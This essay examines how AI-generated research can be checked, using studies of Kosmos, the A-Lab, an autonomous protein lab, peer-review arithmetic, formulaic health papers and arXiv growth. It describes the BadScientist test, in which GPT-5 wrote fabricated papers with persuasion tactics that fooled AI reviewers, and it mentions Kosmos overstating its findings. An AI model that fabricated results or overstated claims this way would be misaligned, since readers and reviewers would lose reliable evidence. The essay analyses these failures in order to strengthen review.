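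Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects, though it caught 78 percent of the faults. If one project in ten had a particular fault, the auditor would correctly flag 78 of 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270. An auditor like this can narrow down what a person needs to read, but a journal could not safely reject papers based on its flags alone.

### Kosmos and the accuracy of its statements

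An audit for known faults does not establish whether a report's statements are true. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to judge whether statements in reports from an AI system of the same name were true. Researchers at the company Edison Scientific and the research organisation FutureHouse built the system with several universities.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective. The system then runs cycles of up to ten parallel tasks for up to 12 hours. Some agents analyse the data and others search the literature. Their findings go into a shared record, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and produces three or four reports in which each statement cites code or a paper.

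The evaluators received 102 statements from three reports. They tried to reproduce each one with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had used. They judged 79.4 percent of the statements accurate:

- Data analysis: 85.5 percent, which corresponds to 47 of 55 statements.
- Claims about the literature: 82.1 percent, or 23 of 28.
- Interpretation, which combines the two: 57.9 percent, or 11 of 19.

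Nineteen statements are a small sample, so the true rate for interpretation could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos often mistakes statistical significance for scientific value, and their evaluators found that it tends to make claims that are too strong. Errors of interpretation are also the most serious kind, because interpretation is the part of a report that explains what was discovered.

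A typical discovery in a Kosmos report involves 25 claims. At Kosmos's overall accuracy rate, about five of them would be wrong. The references help a reader find the evidence for a claim, but Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. Their collaborators estimated that a long run did work that would have taken them about six months, so even a quick check of all of it would be a large job.

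Rerunning the code is not enough to check a result, because the calculations can be right while the conclusion goes beyond the data. In one of the published examples, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled. Its calculations were right, and its figures matched those of an earlier human analysis almost exactly. But it also ruled out one explanation, that the brain was making more of certain molecules from scratch. The measurements could not settle this, because they recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it.

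The findings also depend on choices made outside the run. For three of the published examples, preliminary runs gave different results depending on how people prepared the data. Separate runs on the same data also do not always make the same discoveries. In a study of proteins in brain tissue, the team compared reports from cycles 8 and 35 and used those from cycle 8 because their narrative was more cohesive. This may have been a sensible editorial decision, but a reader who saw only the chosen reports would not know what the others contained.

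### The A-Lab dispute

In a physical laboratory, the measurement itself can be hard to interpret. The best-known dispute concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that used specialised machine-learning models rather than today's general agents. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

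In the A-Lab, robots mixed powders, heated them and ground up the product. An X-ray instrument recorded a diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software identified the likely compounds and adjusted a model of each until the calculated peaks matched the measured ones. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab recorded a success; otherwise it tried another recipe. The same automated analysis therefore guided the search and determined whether it had worked.

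A good match does not prove that the compound is the right one, since different structures can produce the same pattern. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the results by hand. They found errors in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many products had more than one of these errors:

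- In 18 cases the model matched the measured peaks very poorly.
- In 8 cases the team had compared the pattern with a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 24 cases there was no evidence that the atoms had the predicted order, and a known compound without that order was a likelier explanation.
- In 3 cases the compound was already in the standard database.

The error about atomic order was the most common, and it began with the predictions. The database that supplied the targets describes crystals in which each element has its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random. A predicted "new" compound may therefore be a known compound modeled with its atoms in order. Diffraction can't always catch the mistake. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays so similarly that it can barely distinguish an ordered arrangement of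 them from a random one. Five of the A-Lab's products belonged to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not claim their interpretations were definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab's team, defended its results in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he had no doubt a person could analyse the samples better, but he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

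In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while four remained inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

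The corrected paper supports the claim that the A-Lab could often make a compound it had no recipe for, although only 30 percent of the 353 recipes it tried worked and many samples contained prominent by-products. The paper no longer claims that the lab discovered dozens of new materials. Sorting out what the 17 days of experiments had produced took more than two years.

### Laboratories directed by a language model

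More recent systems use a general language model to direct the experiments. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) calls these combinations of AI reasoning and laboratory robots "hybrid AI experimental systems". In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks released a preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, about a system that improved cell-free protein synthesis. This technique makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extracts instead of in living cells.

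GPT-5 designed mixtures for synthesizing protein, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model interpreted the data before proposing the next round. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and reached a record low cost after three. The cost per gram of protein fell by 40 percent, and protein per litre rose by 27 percent. R&D World reports that the new cost is $422 per gram, implying an earlier cost of about $700, and that the work took six months with minimal human intervention.

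This result needs less interpretation than the A-Lab's, because the laboratory only has to determine how much protein a mixture produces and what it costs. But the best of 36,000 mixtures will probably look better than it is unless the laboratory measures it again, for the same reason that the best of 20 guessing programs scored 59. The $422 cost is for one fluorescent protein that laboratories commonly use for testing, and other proteins may behave differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant.

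The figures come from the two companies, so an independent replication would be a valuable check. It should be fairly easy to attempt, because another laboratory can buy the improved mixture from Ginkgo Bioworks and compare it with the older one without building a robotic system or repeating the search.

### Checks that work and what they cost

An AI system can easily produce full logs, but people need a lot of time to read them. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require these logs, together with the code, for every AI-generated paper. Such logs could make an unsupervised system easier to audit than a human team, which rarely records every analysis it tried. However, Luo and colleagues planted some of their faults by altering the code and the logs together, and a dishonest author could alter logs to hide a fault. Logs are much stronger evidence when separate software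 records them and neither the agent nor its operator can change them.

Auditing the logs during a project can also stop a weak result before it reaches a paper. Wang and colleagues reviewed their own system's records and found five kinds of failure that the system had blocked, downgraded or sent for repair, including outdated numbers and unsupported statistics. In one image recognition project, a small trial looked promising, but the system held back the general claim because the larger experiments were missing. These cases come from the system's builders, who do not know how many failures their checks missed.

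Hidden test data protect against both leakage and selection. In most of the biomedical tasks that Gao and colleagues used, the agents could not open the files with the test labels, and a separate program calculated the final score. Somebody has to collect these data, keep them secret and run the evaluation. The data also become less effective with repeated use, because each score that a system receives gives it a little information about the test.

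Gao and colleagues also tested a method on datasets that their agents had not used to develop it. The agents had improved predictions of how mutations affect the binding of a coronavirus protein, raising the main measure of accuracy by 12.5 percent. Without further changes, the same method raised the average score across 217 protein datasets by 6.5 percent. One would expect a smaller gain outside the dataset used to select the method, though the datasets also differ in difficulty. The 6.5 percent figure is the better guide to how the method will perform on a new protein.

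Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best answer. An AI system can write the plan with almost no effort. But if it already has the data, it could run 100 analyses and then register the one that worked, so the plan has to be public before the system gets the data. This makes preregistration awkward for a system like Kosmos, whose purpose is to explore data without a fixed hypothesis. A reasonable compromise is to treat its findings as hypotheses and preregister a test of the best ones on new data.

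Independent replication is the most convincing check and usually the most expensive. If luck alone produces a certain result one time in 20, it will produce that result in both of two studies only one time in 400, provided the studies are independent. Two laboratories that use the same faulty software to read diffraction patterns can make the same mistake, and so can two runs of one AI system.

Kosmos proposed that certain neurons are vulnerable in ageing because the genes that keep an "eat-me" signal off the cell's surface lose activity. Edison's own data-analysis agent found the pattern again in repeated runs on the same data, which mainly shows that the calculation was sound. The Kosmos team then found a smaller effect in mouse data from another group and a comparable trend in human brain tissue, which is much better evidence that the pattern is real. It is still only a correlation, and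 laboratory experiments would be needed to show that the lost gene activity causes the damage.

### Where checking is cheap

The price of a good check varies much more between fields than the price of an AI-written paper does.

| Kind of claim | A good check | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-learning method is better | Run the code on hidden test data | Computing time and an organiser who keeps the data secret |
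| A pattern exists in biological data | Look for it in another group's data | Expert time and a second suitable dataset |
| A chemical mixture works better | Measure it in another laboratory | Materials, equipment and staff |
| A compound is new | Reanalyse the measurements and use other techniques | Specialists, and sometimes a purer sample |
| A treatment helps patients | Run a clinical trial | Patients, ethical approval and often several years |

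Machine learning results are the cheapest in the table to check, and a conference that required working code could automate many of the checks. But a hidden test shows only how well a method scores, not whether the paper's explanation is right. Engineering results with a clear target, such as the cost of a protein, are also fairly cheap to check once somebody has the product.

Results are hard to check when the effect is slow to appear, the experiment involves people, or nobody can collect the data again. A historian who doubts an AI system's conclusion about population registers from Qing-dynasty China can reanalyse the same registers but cannot collect new data from the population they describe. In such fields, a system can generate plausible findings as fast as in machine learning, but the evidence needed to tell which are true may take years to arrive or may not exist.

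## When papers are cheaper to produce than to check

If authors submit many more bad papers, reviewers who are as careful as before can still let far more bad research into the literature. The quality of accepted papers depends on the mix of submissions as well as on the reviewers.

### The arithmetic of review

Call a paper sound if its evidence supports its claims. Let *p* be the share of submissions that are sound, *s* the share of sound papers that pass review, and *f* the share of unsound papers that also pass. The sound share of everything that passes is then:

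*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose reviewers pass 90 percent of sound papers and 10 percent of unsound ones. The table shows the results for a journal that first receives 500 papers of each kind, then another 9,000 unsound ones because they have become cheap to write.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound submissions | 500 | 500 |
| Unsound submissions | 500 | 9,500 |
| Sound papers that pass | 450 | 450 |
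| Unsound papers that pass | 50 | 950 |
| Sound share of submissions (*p*) | 50% | 5% |
| Sound share of papers that pass | 90% | 32% |

For 90 percent of the papers that pass to be sound again, reviewers would have to pass only one in 190 unsound papers, instead of one in ten, without rejecting any more of the sound ones. Reviewers with ten times as much to read are more likely to get worse. If they pass 20 percent of the unsound papers, the share of passed papers that are sound falls to 19 percent.

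Ioannidis (2005) argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that the chance of a finding being true depends partly on what share of the relationships tested in a field are real. An AI system that tests thousands of relationships with no particular reason to expect any of them lowers that share, which makes a finding less likely to be true.

Under the formula, *p* can rise or fall. A system that produced mostly sound papers would raise it, but somebody would still have to read them. If an expert needed 40 hours for each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, reading them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. The 40 hours is an assumption; some manuscripts would take an afternoon and others months, and a Lean proof leaves less to check.

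Ordinary papers take less time to check, but checking one still costs much more than producing one with AI. Four hours of reviewing at an assumed $50 an hour costs $200, about 13 times the $15 that Sachs gives as the price of a paper from Sakana's 2024 system.

This can happen even when authors are honest and their tools work well. *The unintended consequences of large language models* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models how researchers divide their time, assuming that AI saves time and introduces no errors. Suppose AI cuts the unavoidable work of preparing a paper, such as drawing figures and formatting references, from four weeks to one. The author can now finish the next paper sooner, and so gives up more output by spending another week checking the current one. In the model, authors respond by publishing weaker projects and developing each one less thoroughly.

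The result depends on which work AI speeds up. If it shortens the search for a promising project, authors become more selective about what they publish but still develop each paper less. If it speeds up the extra checks, papers become more thorough. An unsupervised system could do those checks cheaply, so in principle it could produce better papers as well as more of them. But its operator has to ask for the checks, and will have little reason to if journals reward the number of papers.

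### Formulaic papers from open health data

The clearest measurements of growth in low-quality papers come from health research. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download the data, and free software can load them directly into an analysis. An author can therefore pick one factor and one disease, look for a statistical association, and write up the result using a template.

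*Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers of this type published over ten years. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Twenty-eight of the papers each linked a single factor, such as muscle mass or vitamin C intake, to depression. At the usual threshold, one in 20 tests of a nonexistent effect will look significant by chance, so a researcher who runs 28 tests should demand stronger evidence from each. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for 28 tests, only 13 of the associations remained significant. The other 15 may still be real, but the correction may also be too mild, because nobody knows how many more associations researchers tested and left out when they found nothing.

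Many authors also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out available survey years. Choosing which years to include gives an author several chances to find a period in which the association appears.

Some papers repeat each other almost exactly. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same outcome as another paper in the set. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Journals published one association, between a diet and lifestyle score and chronic kidney disease, six times in a year.

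Repetition can make a weak finding look well established. A careful analysis of NHANES found that the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues counted three simpler papers that still reported the link. Together, those three papers had 30 citations, while the careful analysis had two.

The problem extends beyond one survey. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) compared publication counts for 36 health datasets with forecasts based on data from 2014 to 2022. Counts for nine datasets grew much faster than forecast, and the papers had more formulaic titles. For example, among papers on a US mortality database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 to 69 percent in three years. Researchers published 7,655 papers on the nine datasets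 in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast.

Not all of those 11,577 papers are bad. Spick and colleagues did not read them individually, and some of the growth has good causes, such as new data from the UK Biobank, a large store of health records and genetic samples. But the number of papers using the nine datasets grew threefold, while the number of genomics papers, their comparison group, grew only 1.4-fold over the same period. General growth in science is therefore a poor explanation for most of the excess.

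### Output and writing quality across science

In a broader study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, covering fields where low-quality papers are harder to recognise by their titles. They looked for statistical traces of AI writing in the abstracts and counted authors as AI adopters from their first paper with such traces. Adopters then produced 36 percent more papers than similar non-adopters on arXiv, the largest preprint server, 53 percent more on the biology server bioRxiv, and 60 percent more on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

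Timing may explain part of this increase. An author in a productive period writes more papers, and each one is another chance for the detector to find traces of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

The number of papers can rise without their quality falling. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output most, by 43 to 89 percent depending on the preprint server, which suggests that AI partly removed the disadvantage of writing in a foreign language.

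Among preprints without traces of AI, those with more complex writing, meaning longer words and sentences, were more likely to be published later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted preprints, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. Editors who used sophisticated prose as a quick sign of careful work can now be misled by it, just as they have more papers to sort. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on the author's reputation or university instead, which would take away some of the benefit AI has given less established researchers.

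Other evidence suggests that science as a whole has changed less than these studies imply. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. About 1,070 of 14,484 common words changed in frequency after 2022. For example, "underscore" became more common and "good" less common. But most longer trends, including those in the range of topics and the structure of papers, continued without a clear break. The density of scientific terms kept rising, which Bekkerman and colleagues take as evidence that AI has not diluted scientific writing.

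This is good evidence against a general collapse, but it is little help in judging whether results are false. A formulaic paper on vitamin D and depression has the usual sections and plenty of scientific terms even if its result is false. The data also end in 2025, before the steepest rise in submissions.

### Submissions to arXiv

That rise is easiest to see at arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science. Its volunteer moderators check that a paper is suitable but do not review it in full. The Insider (2026) and RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026) give the September figures, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives the October figure.

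| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | 26,646 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | About 42,000 |

Submissions took eight years to double, then almost doubled again in two. Annual growth rose from 30 percent in the year to September 2025 to 51 percent in the following year. Submissions to the artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, while those to other sections doubled. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that moderators are struggling to keep up.

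Such counts can mislead. Early in 2026, the physicist Peter Woit searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics, a field where he had expected AI papers to arrive early. He found 1,137 for January, compared with 659 a year earlier. A reader pointed out that the search might be counting papers by the date of their latest revision, which would inflate recent months. When Woit counted by original submission date instead, the increase fell from 73 percent to 13 percent (Woit 2026, *Looks Like it is Happening…*).

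### Unsupervised or assisted

None of these measurements isolates papers by unsupervised systems. The *Science* data stop in June 2024, before Sakana released its AI Scientist, so they cover people who used AI to help them write. The rise in NHANES papers also began before that release.

Later counts are harder to interpret. Spick and colleagues say that from outside they cannot tell paper mills (businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale) from individuals using language models on their own. A finished paper contains even less evidence of whether a person judged the intermediate steps. arXiv requires authors to disclose their use of AI, but an author who let an agent do everything can describe it as help with coding and writing.

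The openly declared output of unsupervised systems is still small by comparison. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the 936 papers from the agent study described earlier total 1,658, about 4 percent of what arXiv receives in a month, and OpenAI did not publish its manuscripts on arXiv. The measured increase in papers is therefore evidence about a risk that AI-assisted research already creates.

Maupin and colleagues tested how easily AI could disguise a copied NHANES paper. They had language models rewrite published papers, changed the survey years and numbers, and corrected the text by hand, which took about two hours a paper. The leading plagiarism detector found no source that accounted for more than 5 percent of any of the three resulting texts, so none would have raised the usual warning. At that rate, one person could produce perhaps 20 such papers a week. An unsupervised system that made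 the corrections itself would remove that limit.

### Whether checking gets cheaper too

AI can also check papers, and for some errors it already does so cheaply. Liu and colleagues' research system records every number its experiments produce in a register that the paper-writing program cannot alter. Another program compares each number in the draft with the register and rejects the draft if a result has no match. The system also looks up every reference in four databases and removes those that seem invented.

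A journal could run the same reference check on every submission for very little money, but to check the numbers it would need the experiment's records, which authors would have to supply. Reference checks also remove some of the easiest signs of careless work. An editor who finds an invented reference knows that nobody read the paper carefully, but a system that removes invented references may leave a bad experiment untouched.

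A journal would need something closer to an AI reviewer to judge a whole paper. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reviewers could be deliberately fooled. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 use five methods of persuasion to write machine-learning papers with invented data and no experiments. Three older OpenAI models then reviewed the papers.

Jiang and colleagues set two pass marks using 200 real submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference. They set the stricter mark to pass about 32 percent of real submissions, matching the conference's acceptance rate. They set the looser mark at the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance.

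| How the invented paper tried to persuade | Passed, stricter mark | Passed, looser mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Chose convenient comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| Did all five | 52.0% | 69.0% |

Even the least successful method did about as well as real submissions at the stricter mark. So *f* was at least as large as *s*, and review makes the mix worse whenever *f* is larger. If half the submissions were real and passed 32 percent of the time, while the other half used all five methods and passed 52 percent of the time, only 38 percent of accepted papers would be real.

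The reviewers often flagged a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. One of them, o3, gave passing scores to 26 to 52 percent of the papers it had flagged for integrity concerns, depending on the method. Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers explicitly to look for fabrication in a mix of 100 real and invented papers. The share of papers that drew a warning rose from 57 to 86 percent, but the share that passed the stricter mark also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. A journal could fix this fault by requiring a person to look at every flagged paper before accepting it.

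Such a rule needs reliable flags, and these flags were unreliable. Across the three models and two ways of asking, 45 to 67 percent of the judgements were right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best model, o3, caught 82 percent of the invented papers but also flagged 45 percent of the real ones.

The AI reviewers in the test were at a disadvantage because they were weaker than the model that wrote the papers, read each paper only once, and could not search the literature or run code. But the writing agent had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them, which made bad papers easier to catch than they might be in practice. A real author could run a publicly available reviewer on drafts and submit only a version that passed.

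More recent evidence on AI reviewers is more favourable. In the 2026 study of agents working on unpublished NeurIPS questions, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. GPT-6 Astra took minutes to find both of the mismatches it was asked about in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code. These are small tests, and in both cases people already had good reason to suspect a problem. But AI reviewers don't have to be very good to match human reviewers, nearly all of whom missed the planted flaw described earlier.

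An imperfect AI check can still help if people review what it lets through. The auditor that Luo and colleagues gave full logs and code flagged 78 percent of the faulty projects and 30 percent of the sound ones. Suppose the overwhelmed journal in the first table used it to screen its 10,000 submissions:

1. The auditor lets through 350 of the 500 sound papers and 2,090 of the 9,500 unsound ones.
2. Human reviewers now have 2,440 papers to read, about a quarter as many as before.
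3. They pass 315 sound papers and 209 unsound ones, so 60 percent of what passes is sound, instead of 32 percent.

The drawback is that no person reads 150 sound papers. The calculation also assumes that the auditor and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, that the auditor's results for single faults apply to whole papers, and that every author provides genuine logs. It does not account for repeated attempts. If an unsound paper has a 22 percent chance of getting past the auditor, an author who privately tests ten versions with independent results has a 92 percent chance that at least one gets through. Cheap checking therefore helps most when authors cannot test their papers against it before submitting.

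### Limits and penalties at arXiv

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. According to ETV Bharat (2026), moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's comments left in the text. A section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. After the ban, arXiv will take the author's papers only once a recognised journal or conference has accepted them.

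This rule punishes carelessness, which is easier to prove than unsound research. It should encourage authors to read what they submit, but they can also avoid punishment by using software to delete invented references.

On 1 October arXiv went further and limited each author to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators spend time on those too. The Insider reports that arXiv describes the limit as temporary. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, says a relatively small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

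A paper counts only against the author who uploads it, so five regular co-authors can still submit ten papers a month. People with no interest in the research could also lend their names. But arXiv requires newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author, which makes it harder to create extra accounts.

Submissions still rose about 4 percent in October, mostly because the month has an extra day. The daily average barely changed, from roughly 1,345 to 1,355. One month is too little to show whether the limit worked, especially without knowing how many papers would have arrived otherwise. Total submissions may also be the wrong measure. If Dietterich is right about the small group of authors, the limit could save moderators a lot of time while barely affecting the total.

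### Rules at journals and conferences

Journals have mostly acted against particular kinds of paper. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone and require further research, such as a test on other data. This policy lets editors quickly reject template papers, but it also blocks careful analyses by researchers who have no other data.

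Maupin and colleagues suggest that such rules may have diverted low-quality papers instead of reducing their number. The timing offers some support, since papers on two other US health databases increased most sharply in 2025. But Spick and colleagues saw no sign that authors were abandoning the older datasets, so the new papers may have added to the total instead of replacing papers on those datasets.

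Other journals ask for explanations. The *Journal of Global Health* requires authors who use open data to address five points about their analysis. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* argues that this probably won't work for long, because AI can write the explanations too. The same objection applies to any rule that only requires authors to write more.

Spick and colleagues would rather control access to the data and require authors to register their analysis in advance. Their own figures show that access controls are not enough. TriNetX, a database of patient records, is open only to licensed institutions, yet the number of papers using it increased eightfold between 2022 and 2025, mostly from the United States. Registration is more promising, because it would reveal how many associations an author had tested. More radically, they also suggest treating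 any simple association in a public dataset as already known, since anybody can compute it in moments, so that nobody would gain a publication by writing it up.

Conferences can penalise people who break their rules, but many ICML reviewers who were banned from using AI used it anyway. Requiring authors to disclose AI use has the same weakness, because only the honest ones will do so.

### Changing the incentives

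Submission fees address the cost imbalance more directly. Suppose a publication is worth $1,000 to an author, an unsound paper costs $15 to produce, and one in ten unsound papers passes review. Each unsound submission brings the author $100 on average, for a profit of $85. A $100 fee turns that into a loss of $15. A sound paper that passes nine times in ten is still worth submitting, because it brings in $900 on average before the fee and production costs.

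*Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) argues that, in general, fees encourage authors to hold back weak papers, which reduces reviewers' workload. Its own model charges nothing for the first submission but charges authors who challenge a rejection. Either fee would be hard on researchers with little money, while a paper mill could pass it on to its customers.

Mathematicians are experimenting with separate places for AI results. RMF24 describes a site called Hexagon that collects "pre-preprints", AI-generated papers that people still have to check and understand. Harvard CMSA's summit report also lists repositories for such results among useful new ways to publish. These repositories would let readers decide how much unchecked work to see, but they depend on authors being willing to post there instead of on arXiv.

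*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes a quicker first stage of peer review. Authors would sort short summaries of one another's papers, ten at a time, and only the better-ranked papers would go on to full review. If 20 people sorted each summary and each set of ten took an hour, the first stage would take about two hours of human time per paper. A good paper could miss full review if the sorting is much less accurate than a full review, but in the paper's simulations, a first stage as reliable as a single review removed only 0.3 percent of the very best papers.

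Nobody has tested the design on real submissions, and authors might rank their rivals low. The design's model also leaves out low-effort papers, which are what a flood of submissions would bring. The summary could be the easiest part of such a paper for an AI system to write well.

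## Research results that are dangerous because they are correct

In 2002, virologists at Stony Brook University in New York State reported that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Health authorities learned from the experiment that destroying every stock of a virus may not get rid of it for good, but anyone who wanted a stock could also learn that they might be able to make one. Research like this is called dual-use because its correct results can be used for harm as well as good.

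Proof assistants, referees and replications filter out false results, so they offer no protection against a result that is dangerous because it works. They can even make such a result more dangerous. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 ways to break a code and only one works. An attacker who tests them in random order will need about 50 tests on average to find it, but won't need any if the system checks its own proposals and returns only the one that works.

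When AI systems produce unreliable results, attackers have to test a result before they can rely on it. This gives some protection in fields where a test takes months and a laboratory, but almost none where it takes minutes on a laptop. False results, by contrast, do the least damage where checking is easy. Defenders need confirmed results too, since nobody will replace a working system because of a weakness that may not exist. The danger depends on who gets the confirmed result first and how long a remedy takes.

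### What supervision and cost change

Even without laws, people who do hazardous research face obstacles. Scientists may refuse to take part, a large team leaves witnesses, and only some people can afford an expensive project. If each member of a ten-person team independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing or going to the police, there would be about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that nobody did, compared with 90 percent for one person working alone. Real teams offer less protection because a leader can choose people who are likely to agree.

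AI assistants already weaken this protection, because a person with a good one needs fewer colleagues. But that person still has to know enough to choose the approach and notice when it has failed. An unsupervised system could do much of that too, so people who could never have led such a project might attempt one.

A supervisor who intends harm won't halt a dangerous project. A model can refuse to help, but a user can reword the request and try again in a new session, whereas a human colleague would remember the first request.

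*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* argues that existing ethical and legal frameworks for research are poorly suited to AI agents, and that laboratories and journals should consider which tasks to leave unautomated. Deciding whether to release a hazardous result is a good candidate for human control. The decision takes little time compared with the research, so leaving it to a person would barely slow the work. However, this would restrain only operators who already want to be careful.

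### The "Risks of AI scientists" framework

*Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fuller attempts to classify these dangers. It sorts risks by the user's intent, the scientific field and the effect on the surroundings, and proposes three groups of safeguards. The table shows whether each part of this framework separates unsupervised research from assisted research.

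| Part of the framework | What it covers | What changes without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Malicious requests, including ones split into harmless-looking parts, and unintended harm | The categories stay the same, but fewer people can notice unintended harm |
| Scientific field | Chemical, biological, radiological, physical and informational risks, and emerging technologies | Nothing |
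| Effect on the surroundings | Harm to nature, human health, or society and the economy | Nothing |
| Human regulation | Certified developers, licensed users, audits and review committees | The licensed user may not have seen the work |
| Agent alignment | Training and testing agents to avoid harmful sequences of actions | This has to work without anyone to correct it |
| Agent regulation and environmental feedback | Limits on tools, simulated trials, and expert approval of critical steps | The approvals disappear |

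The three risk categories barely distinguish research done with an AI assistant from research done by an agent on its own. A person who breaks a cipher with an assistant's help would get the same classification as an agent that breaks it alone. Tang and colleagues instead treat supervision as a remedy, recommending closer expert oversight where automatic safeguards are still immature and more freedom for an agent only as it meets safety targets. The framework would fit unsupervised systems better if it also recorded who saw the intermediate results and how much an attempt cost.

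Tang and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to an agent's behaviour and less to its output alone. This suits accidents, such as a robot mixing the wrong chemicals, better than discoveries. An agent can stay inside its permitted environment, use only approved tools and still return a method that would do great harm. Simulated trials, which they also recommend, may not help either, because in cryptography a successful simulation of an attack produces a working attack.

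### Claude's attacks on cryptographic algorithms

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private and show that a website or message is authentic. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview developed both attacks, neither of which affects any system in use.

HAWK is a proposed digital signature method designed to remain secure against quantum computers. After two years of expert review, it had reached the third round of a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could be found efficiently, but nobody knew whether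 this could be done for HAWK's lattice until the model found such a symmetry.

For a small version of HAWK, this attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from about 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal.

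The other attack concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its type. The version attacked here scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions to judge the full version's security margin. The model sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack remains completely impractical because it builds on earlier work in which the attacker obtains the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

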